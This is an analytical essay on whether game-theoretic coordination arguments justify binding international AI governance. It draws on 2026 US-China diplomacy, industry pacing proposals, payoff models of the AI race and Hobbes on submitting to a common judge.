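# Do coordination and public-goods arguments justify binding international governance of AI development?

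## The question: when may an international body bind those who disagree?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules and institutions through which states try to manage together a technology that crosses their borders. Nearly all of it so far is voluntary. Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. They usually argue that AI development is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party's reasonable choice leads to a result that is worse for all than another they could have reached. On this view, each company and each state has reason to develop advanced AI as fast as possible (racing) because the others will, although all would be safer if they all limited or slowed development (restraint). This argument seems to lead almost directly to an international body that can hold everyone to restraint,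 including the unwilling.

Even if cooperating would serve the interests of a group's members, it does not follow that anyone has the right to force a member to cooperate, and it is a further claim that the member has a duty to obey. Philosophers have argued over these claims about rights and duties for centuries, mostly with a state and its citizens in mind, and it is far from obvious how much of what they found applies to governments and AI developers.

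A hypothetical cap on training runs, the computations that produce AI models, can serve as an example. Under this cap, no developer anywhere could carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without a licence. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used that figure as a reporting threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The number is only illustrative, and the cap may be a bad rule. But it is easy to state, it burdens those who comply, and a single developer who ignores it could undo its benefits for everyone else.

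### What "binding" means

Suppose first that a hundred governments sign a declaration against runs above the cap. A government that still permits them has gone back on its word, and others may trust it less, but it has broken no law.

A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that join it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must perform a treaty in good faith, but the treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent. If China ratified the cap and the United States did not, Chinese developers would have to stop at 10²⁶ operations, while American developers could continue. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, also binds only its parties. It does not limit training runs, and parties may exclude their national security activities.

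Some treaties go further and let a majority bind a member that voted no. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, allows two-thirds of the parties voting to tighten the schedule for a substance already on the list, if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new schedule binds every party. Under similar rules, a cap could be lowered to 10²⁵ operations over the objection of a member that had agreed to the voting procedure but not to the lower cap.

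Binding a state that never joined is rarer still. The closest case is the United Nations Security Council, whose fifteen members can make decisions that all 193 UN member states must carry out, though most have no vote. Even these states accepted the Council's powers when they joined the UN. A decision also needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The United States and China, the two states that lead in AI, are both permanent members, so the existing body with the widest power to bind states could not impose a cap on them.

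A binding body is an international institution whose subjects must obey its rules, including those they disagree with, or face consequences. Under the principle of state consent, a state is bound only by international rules it has accepted. Declarations and ordinary treaties are consistent with this principle. Majority voting weakens it, because a member can be bound by a rule it voted against, and imposing a cap on non-members would violate it.

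### Reasons, pressure, legitimacy, authority

Whether a rule is legally binding is a separate question from what anyone may do to a party that rejects it. Advocates of international control of AI often conflate four different conclusions about the second question.

The weakest claim is that the parties have reason to cooperate. If the United States and China would each prefer a cap that both keep to a race without limits, each has a reason to agree to the cap. A government that ignores this reason is foolish, but that doesn't give anyone else the right to bind it.

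A second conclusion is that others may press the reluctant party by making it worse off if it refuses. American export controls are an example. Three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Defenders of such a measure have to show that a country may decline to sell its chips, but not that China owes Washington obedience. A Chinese laboratory that trained a larger model on Chinese chips would not be defying any order addressed to it.

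Legitimacy is more than this, because a legitimate body has moral permission to make and enforce rules and a claim that others not interfere. If an agency with inspectors and the power to fine is legitimate, it does no wrong when it inspects a data centre and fines the operator, and the operator's government may not obstruct it. But legitimacy in this sense does not create a duty to obey, so a developer that exceeds the cap and pays the fine has not breached one. The developer may have acted badly for other reasons, such as putting people at risk, but the agency's rule did not add to those reasons.

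Authority would add a right to give directives that others have a duty to obey. If the agency has it, a developer ought to stay under 10²⁶ operations because the agency chose that number, even if the developer's own engineers have good grounds to think that three times as much would be safe. This is a lot to ask of anyone, and even more to ask of a government that never agreed to the agency.

The word "must" covers all four, which is partly why they are easily confused. The word "we" adds to the confusion. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), Chesterman, a scholar of international law, reviews a long book by Matthijs Maas on global AI governance and finds more than 400 uses of "we" in it. He objects that explaining why "we" need global governance does not explain why those who hold power would create it. A similar objection applies to rights, because even if "we" would all gain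 from a cap, that does not establish which of us may impose it on the rest.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty expert members assess evidence but may not prescribe policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. Neither can oblige a state or a company to do anything. This is typical of international responses to AI, which Chesterman describes as "overwhelmingly non-binding" and unevenly representative. He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, all wealthy, were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred were party to none. He also says that when governments discussed the matter at a UN summit that year, they were unwilling to create an ambitious institution and even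 less willing to fund one.

At a bilateral summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published nearly the same sentences, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text uses "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House left open what would count as an incident. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) thought the steps worthwhile, though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

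The next exchange was due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said beforehand that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models and set up a direct line for serious incidents. He made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

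The meeting produced little. Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump then told an American broadcaster that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The next day Bessent reported a more definite understanding, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions no separate session of the new dialogue. The understanding, if it holds, covers the use of AI in war and would leave developers free to train models of any size.

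The United States clearly opposes a binding international body for AI. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote two days later, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", and that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

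China's stated position is more favourable to the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions, within the UN framework, on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2026 China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, which Roytburg describes as an offer to share the technology with the developing world. Supporting an institution is easy while nobody has said what powers it would have. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a means of denying technology to others, and it may have had measures such as a cap on training runs in mind. Trump says that China shares his wish to leave AI as it is.

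### What the companies have proposed

Much of the pressure for international rules in 2026 came from inside the industry. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. Their request was for the means of restraint, which is a separate matter from who may impose it and on whom.

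In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown. He wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions on China and also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In the terms above, he was recommending pressure on China while also appealing to it with shared reasons. China's foreign ministry responded to the pressure by complaining of "fearmongering", and a state-run newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook.

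Amodei put a more gradual plan to the Security Council later that month. According to Roytburg, it would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. It would then add methods for governments to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system. At the same meeting, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the common claim that no company can slow down alone.

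The proposals that followed in November are more forceful, but neither would let an international majority impose a cap on a state that voted against it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law for the leading laboratories, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Amodei's law would have a government bind companies on its own territory, where hardly anyone disputes that it can legislate, while the OpenAI plan would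 have the companies bind themselves. A binding international body therefore needs a good deal more justification than either plan.

According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that ends up serving the firms it is supposed to restrain. The charge has some merit. Roytburg observes that heavy testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet, and Clement Delangue, who runs the open-model company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. A rule can still be good if it suits the firm that proposes it. But the charge weakens the claim that a rule would be better for everybody, and it weakens the standing of any body that let the largest companies it governs help write its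 rules.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a binding body is seldom set out in full. With its steps made explicit it looks like this.

1. AI development is a collective action problem.
2. A binding rule would give a result that is better for all.
3. Nothing less coercive would do.
4. When parties face such a problem and nothing less coercive would solve it, an international body may bind them to the rule.
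5. This holds also for parties who deny the danger.

It would follow that an international body may hold every state and developer to the cap, including those who think it pointless.

The opening premise depends on what the parties want. If a government would rather win the race than see everyone slow down, it does not see mutual restraint as an improvement and does not face the problem that the premise describes. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", ABC News reported. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which cooperation is easier therefore depends on the parties' preferences, which are in dispute.

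"Better for all" in premise 2 is also a strict condition, because collective action arguments rely on each party getting something it prefers. A cap might bring a large gain to the world as a whole and still leave some countries worse off, such as those that hope to catch up and would be blocked by the cap. The total gain would be a respectable reason for the cap, but it would not be a collective action argument.

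The third premise is a comparison, and it has to be made against real alternatives: incident channels, export controls, national laws like the one Amodei wants, and agreements between laboratories. Most of these are months old or exist only on paper, so the claim that they will fail is a prediction. That prediction may be a good one, and a defender of the cap can fairly reply that waiting for the evidence could itself be dangerous.

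Premise 4 moves the argument from factual claims to a moral one. Its principle does not hold for all collective action problems. The shopkeepers on a street might all gain if every shop closed on Sundays, and find that no amount of persuasion achieves this, but that would hardly entitle the majority to padlock a shop that opened. The argument therefore needs a further reason why AI is different, perhaps the size of the stakes or the fairness of sharing the burden. The word "may" is also ambiguous. It could express a claim of legitimacy, which gives the body permission to enforce the cap, or a claim of authority, which gives every developer a duty to obey. A reason good enough to justify the permission might not be good enough to justify the duty.

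Premise 5 explicitly extends premise 4 to states that never wanted the cap. Without it, a reader could easily accept premise 4 while thinking only of states that want the cap but cannot trust one another to keep it, and then apply it to unwilling states without noticing the extension. Someone might object that premise 5 is redundant because premise 4 already covers all parties, but premise 4 would then have to be defended for both kinds of state.

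The extension is also the hardest part to defend. Suppose two states exceed the cap. The first is a free rider, which wants the safety that the cap brings but leaves other states to comply. We can argue for binding it because it takes advantage of those states, and because a rule that bound everyone would give it something it prefers to the race. The second is an honest holdout. Its scientists have judged from the evidence that runs above 10²⁶ operations add little danger and bring a great deal of benefit, so it does not think the cap is worth the benefit it would lose. Neither argument applies to the holdout, which would be content for every other state to exceed the cap too.

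The defender could reply that the cap is better for the holdout whatever the holdout believes. That may be true if the danger is real, but then the argument no longer rests on what the parties want. It rests on a judgement about the danger, which the holdout disputes. If we use the holdout's own estimate instead, the cap makes it worse off, and premise 2 is false.

The defender cannot simply exempt the holdouts either. One developer above the cap might be enough to cause the harm the cap is meant to prevent. And if sincere disbelief earned an exemption, every state that wanted to race would have a reason to claim disbelief, and outsiders would struggle to tell which were sincere.

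The difficulty extends beyond small or eccentric states. Trump thinks the risks are manageable, according to the headline *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). His government is perhaps a mixed case among holdouts, since it takes the risk of incidents seriously enough to have proposed an alert system to China but rejects any international control over development. A state can accept that there is some danger, think it much smaller than Amodei does, and refuse the cap on that ground. A premise that covered only states that deny the danger outright would not apply to it.

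Another way to defend binding the holdout is to appeal to harm instead of shared benefits. The police may stop a drunk driver who sincerely believes he is driving well, without showing that he gains by it, because he endangers other people. An enormous training run might also endanger others. But the driver lives under a legislature that has set the limit and courts that can decide whether he was over it, regardless of his opinion of his driving. No court or legislature has that authority over the United States or China on the dangers of AI, and premise 5 was supposed to establish whether anyone may create one over their objection.

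## Collective action problems and whether the AI race is one

Premise 1 is that AI development is a collective action problem. That term covers several different situations, which call for different remedies. Some require penalties. In others, the parties need only good information about each other or an obvious rule to settle on, so a body with the power to punish is unnecessary.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to tell these situations apart. Suppose that two states, A and B, can each restrain their developers, say by keeping them to the cap, or let them race. Four letters name what a state can get:

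- T, the temptation payoff, goes to a state that races while the other restrains.
- R, the reward, goes to each state if both restrain.
- P, the punishment, goes to each if both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a state that restrains while the other races.

The order in which a state ranks these four payoffs determines which game it is in.

### Four games and their remedies

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. In the table below and those that follow, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

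| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Most advocates of a binding body seem to have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In a simple example, states A and B each choose whether to race or restrain. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same holds for B, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Promises do not help, because A would do better by racing even if it trusted B completely. But if a body could reliably impose a penalty of 3 on any state that raced, racing would bring A 2 if B restrained and −2 if B raced, so restraint would be better in both cases. A state in a prisoner's dilemma can thus want a rule that binds it, provided the rule also binds its rival.

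In an assurance game, R is greater than T, so a state that expects restraint prefers to restrain. But P is still greater than S, so a state that expects a race prefers to race. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, gives these payoffs for it under another common name, the stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
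| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria here, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. With these numbers, A should restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A lacks a reason to believe that B will restrain, but trustworthy information from inspections or records of computer use could provide one. If that information is good enough, punishment is unnecessary.

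Pure coordination is even easier. Suppose A and B have accepted a cap and need a common method for counting the operations in a training run.

| | B uses method 1 | B uses method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses method 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses method 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither state cares which counting method they use, and neither gains by departing from the one they settle on. They need a salient rule, one that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. The figure of 10²⁶ is somewhat salient because it is a round number and an American executive order had already used it. Real standards are seldom this neutral. A counting method may favor one country's techniques, in which case both states will want a common rule but disagree about which one.

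Chicken, the last of the four games, is named after the contest where two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves. Its payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so mutual racing is the worst outcome.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, each state wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If A can convince B that it will race no matter what, B's best reply is to hold back. Each state therefore has a reason to commit to racing before the other does, but if both commit, each gets 0. The states instead need to commit to restraint before either begins to threaten. Because a state gains more from racing while the other holds back (T) than from mutual restraint (R), breaking those commitments must also carry a penalty.

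*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game. These pairings are a reasonable first guess, but a capability race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the payoffs rank in a particular order, and a modest change in the level of danger can change that order.

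### How the danger changes the game

Let mutual restraint be worth 6 to each state. A state that races alone gets 10 and its rival gets 0, unless a catastrophe occurs, which has probability p and is worth −90 to both. If both race, each can expect 5, an even chance of 10, but two hurried programmes now make the probability of catastrophe 2p. The payoffs are then:

- T = 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p
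- R = 6
- P = 5(1 − 2p) − 90(2p) = 5 − 190p
- S = 0(1 − p) − 90p = −90p

If p is below 4%, T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 4% and 5%, P still exceeds S but T no longer exceeds R, so each does best by matching the other's choice, which makes it an assurance game. Above 5%, restraint is best for each state whatever the other does.

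| | p = 1% | p = 4.5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone (T) | 9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Both restrain (R) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race (P) | 3.1 | −3.55 | −14 |
| Restrain alone (S) | −0.9 | −4.05 | −9 |
| Game | prisoner's dilemma | assurance game | restraint always best |

In this example, the case for enforcement weakens as the danger grows, at least for states that see the danger correctly. When the risk is large, self-interest is enough to restrain them, so they need a penalty only when the risk is small enough to be worth running alone.

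The line between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game is less sharp in practice than it looks in the table. When p is between 4% and 5%, a state that restrains is better off by 100p − 4 if its rival also restrains and worse off by 5 − 100p if its rival races. It should therefore restrain only if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is above 5 − 100p. At 4.8% that threshold is 20%, and a few satellite photographs might make a state that confident. At 4.2% it is 80%, and two governments that distrust each other could easily be less confident than that.

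The example also depends on how much a second racer adds to the danger. I doubled it, but nobody knows the right figure.

If a second racer adds no danger, the payoff when both sides race (P) is always greater than the payoff from restraint while the rival races (S), so restraint is never the best reply to a rival that races. If a second racer triples the danger, S exceeds P for a range of parameter values. Within that range the game is chicken, and restraint is the best reply to a rival that races.

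| Danger when both race | Prisoner's dilemma | Middle band | Restraint always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | below 4% | assurance game at all higher values | never |
| 2p | below 4% | assurance game, 4% to 5% | above 5% |
| 3p | below about 2.6% | chicken, about 2.6% to 4% | above 4% |

### When the two states disagree about the danger

The example so far assumes that both states have the same estimate of p, but experts disagree widely about the risk, and there is no reason to expect governments to agree more. Suppose that A puts p at 1%, B puts it at 4.5%, and each knows the other's estimate. A sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. B would hold back if A did, but it knows A will race, and it prefers a payoff of −3.55 from racing to −4.05 from holding back, so it races too. A binding rule would give each state 6. By their own estimates, A would gain 2.9 from the rule and B would gain 9.55,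 so both have reason to sign even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than four.

Now suppose that B puts p at 10%, so B will choose restraint whatever A does. A can then race alone and expect a payoff of 9, whereas a rule that held both to restraint would give it 6. By A's estimate the rule makes it worse off, so premise 2 is false. If A's estimate of p then rose to 4.5%, A would join B in restraint without any rule.

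| A's estimate | B's estimate | Without a rule | A expects without / with the rule | B expects without / with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | both race | 3.1 / 6 | −3.55 / 6 |
| 1% | 10% | A races alone | 9 / 6 | −9 / 6 |
| 4.5% | 10% | both restrain | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |

Disagreement can therefore defeat premise 2, but whether it does depends on what each state would do without a rule. A government that is very frightened and says so can make the other state less willing to accept one. A would accept the rule if it expected B to race, but B's evident alarm leads A to expect that B will hold back even without a rule.

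B could threaten to race unless A restrains. A would then be choosing between 3.1 and 6 and would give way if it believed the threat. But B expects −14 from carrying out the threat and −9 from dropping it, so A has little reason to believe B unless B has already bound itself to follow through. B could also offer A something for agreeing to the rule. The rule leaves A only 3 worse off and B 15 better off, so there may well be a concession, perhaps on trade or chips, that leaves both better off. Such a bargain would make premise 2 true again, but it would also weaken premise 3, since A would accept the cap in exchange for the concession and nobody would have to impose it.

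### Where the published models put the threshold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and exactly one of them gets there first. The winner receives V₁ and the other country V₂. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost c on both.

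A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. If winning is worth V₁, losing is worth V₂ and the danger is c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c. With V₁ = 10, V₂ = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 2 and an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is more than 2. Their title suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't establish which of the two games the United States and China are playing.

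*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, responds to writers who think that the winner takes all and that no one can risk stopping. In its model, a mutual pause is worth zero, and whoever builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, loses control of it with probability p, which means doom for both sides. Racing against a rival that has paused is then better than pausing only if p is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The essay assumes that defeat is as bad as victory is good, but the threshold would be the same however bad defeat was, because a state deciding whether to race against a paused rival is in no danger of losing.

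That last point is a good one, and people who argue for racing often miss it. The title is still too strong, because under the author's own formula the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever p is below the threshold. To show that p is above it, the author relies on the heads of AI companies, two of whom, Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the probability at 10% or more. But the person who would have to sign a treaty for the United States is the president, who thinks the risks are manageable.

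Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive a third threshold in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. They assume that a winner who raced loses control with probability 15% and that a winner who paused to work on safety never does. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, racing is the only stable outcome under these formulas when C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game. Above about 8.9, each does best to pause whatever the other does.

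These thresholds fall steeply if speed matters less to who wins. In the case above, a state that races against a paused rival wins about 82% of the time. If the technology is twice as uncertain in the model's terms, the racing state wins only about 68% of the time, and the two thresholds drop to roughly 0.8 and 2.2. In the RAND model, x represents the same consideration. The essay's threshold is the hardest to meet because it assumes a lone racer is certain to win. With a 15% risk, doom has to be about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good before the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Roussel and colleagues' formula gives the same figure if a lone racer always wins and a mutual pause counts as zero. The models differ more in how much a state gains by cutting corners than in their logic.

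Roussel and colleagues also model a race in which one state starts ahead. Suppose its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states pause. By the model's formulas, the leading state will then pause once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it would probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The trailing state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the trailing state races, and a binding moratorium would make it worse off. So premise 2 can fail even when the two states agree entirely about the danger and differ only in their position.

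### If the rival is going to race anyway

In the RAND model and the August essay, the best reply to a racing rival is always to race. Both assume that one racer creates as much danger as two, so a state that holds back gives up its chance of winning without reducing the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. In the moratorium model, the risk depends on how careful the winner is, and a state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning safely. Pausing can therefore be the best reply in that model if losing control is bad enough.

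Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the assumption furthest. Each player in the model chooses between deploying AGI first and letting the rival do so. If the system is safe with probability π and a catastrophe does damage D to each player, both lose (1 − π)D on average, whoever deploys first. This loss cancels when a player compares the two options, so a larger catastrophe does not deter either player. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and shows that this region grows as D grows.

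The algebra is correct, but it compares racing alone with restraining alone and leaves out mutual restraint, which has payoff R. Tan explains the contrast with the RAND model similarly: RAND's model covers countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while in Tan's game the race is under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. Whether Tan's game fits the United States and China depends on what each would do if the other offered to stop. If B would stop in return, A can still obtain R, and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

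Tan also considers a disagreement that the worked example leaves out, in which a state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If the state puts the chance of safety at 95% for its own AI and 85% for the rival's, and a catastrophe means a loss of 90, then this difference adds 9 to its expected payoff from deploying first. The more such a state fears catastrophe, the more reason it has to race. If both states believe their own AI would be safer, at least one of them is mistaken.

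Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a far more hopeful conclusion from assumptions they borrow from advocates of racing. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. A state building superintelligence would then risk an attack by a rival before the project was finished. It could also lose control of a system able to defeat any army, which would be ruinous, and the few people who did control the system could overthrow its government. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game.

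In Katzke and Futerman's example of how a state might still race, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. It would stop if it could bring the 20% below 10%. Better information about China might be enough to do that, and they conclude that a treaty would probably need verification but little enforcement.

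They add that the verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race, but this does not follow. In the worked example at p = 4.2%, mutual restraint is worth 6 and a mutual race −2.98, yet each state must be 80% sure that the other will restrain before it will do so itself. The confidence it needs depends on what it would gain or lose by its own choice, given the other's, so a terrible mutual race makes verification easier only if racing alone is terrible too.

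Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then deny that racing serves a state's own interest, partly because it makes the state's opponent more likely to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, while adding risks that accumulate for both sides could create conditions for cooperation.

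### If both would rather race

In most of these models, each side chooses once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, on a scale where each firm's top speed is 1. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

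The result depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous the race is. Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. Above (1 − g)α, pacing, in which the firms keep their progress level with safety, is stable and all-out racing by both is not. Between the two values, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas give two level firms 0.40 each from pacing and 0.345 from racing, but a leader that slows down while its rival races on gets only 0.340. Secrecy makes this assurance problem worse. If firms can hide their progress for long enough before they release a model, the gain from cheating can outweigh the later retaliation, and pacing breaks down even though both firms would still prefer it.

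In the low-hazard case, by contrast, the firms race because each earns more when they all race than when they all pace. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it is not a prisoner's dilemma or any other collective action problem among the firms. The public may still be in great danger, since Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the firms' share of a disaster. A rule that slowed these firms could be justified by the harm it prevented to other people, but not by any benefit to the firms.

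States can also be in deadlock, where a state would rather have both sides race than have both hold back. It may expect to win, or it may want the medicines and economic growth from AI sooner. Wanting to win is not enough to create deadlock, because in every prisoner's dilemma a state would also rather race alone than have both hold back. RAND's one-shot model and the moratorium model exclude deadlock by assumption. In both, mutual racing adds danger without changing either side's chance of winning, and mutual restraint delays nothing that anyone values.

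The worked example also rules this out by setting the value of mutual restraint at 6. Suppose instead that A cares more about the benefits that restraint would delay, and values mutual restraint at 4. If A puts p at 1%, it values a mutual race at 3.1 and still gains from a cap on both states. If it puts p at 0.5%, it values a mutual race at 4.05, and the cap leaves it slightly worse off. A is then an honest holdout, and premise 1 is false for it.

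## Reasoning that defeats itself when everyone follows it

Two states that disagree about how dangerous AI is can both reason well, yet both race to develop it and end up worse off, by their own estimates, than they would be under a cap. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought this kind of trouble arises whenever people have only their own judgement to rely on, and he concluded in *Leviathan* (1651) that they need a common judge with the power to enforce its decisions.

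### Hobbes on private judgement

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Where there is no common power, each person has a right to do whatever he himself judges necessary to stay alive.
2. People are equal enough that anyone may be a danger to anyone else. The weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies.
3. Since nobody can be sure of the others, the safest course for each is to strike first, which Hobbes calls anticipation.
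4. Promises do not help, because each party remains the judge of whether the other is about to break his word, and any reasonable suspicion releases him from his own.
5. So when all act on private judgement, all live in a state of war and are less safe, although safety was what each of them wanted.
6. No one's reason has any natural standing to settle disputes for the rest.

It follows that each has reason to submit to a common judge, provided that the others submit too.

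The argument works even if only a few people are aggressive. Hobbes thinks that some people enjoy conquest, and that the rest would happily live within modest bounds but must arm themselves against those few. The modest majority are in something like an assurance game.

The sixth step bears most directly on AI, where the parties disagree about facts. Hobbes compares such a dispute to a disagreement over a sum. The two parties must "by their own accord" choose an arbitrator and accept the result, or they will come to blows. He criticizes people who demand that right reason decide but mean their own reason, and he compares them to a card player who treats his longest suit as trumps. The same complaint applies to a government that promises to accept a cap once the science supports it but reserves the right to say what the science supports, and to a government that wants to impose a cap based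 on its own estimate. Hobbes adds that the approval of many people does not make a sum correct, and that nobody who stands to profit from one side's victory should arbitrate. That second condition would rule out the leading AI companies, and probably the leading states.

The argument doesn't establish authority over a party that refuses, or even legitimacy. Hobbes says a person should give up his right to judge for himself only when others will do the same, since doing it alone would make him their prey. The judge they accept gets its authority from the agreement of those who submit. Someone who stays outside remains in the condition of war, where, according to Hobbes, nothing is unjust. He thought kings stood in this condition towards one another, though with less misery for their subjects. The others do the outsider no wrong if they use force against him, but their force falls short of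 legitimacy because he does them no wrong if he resists.

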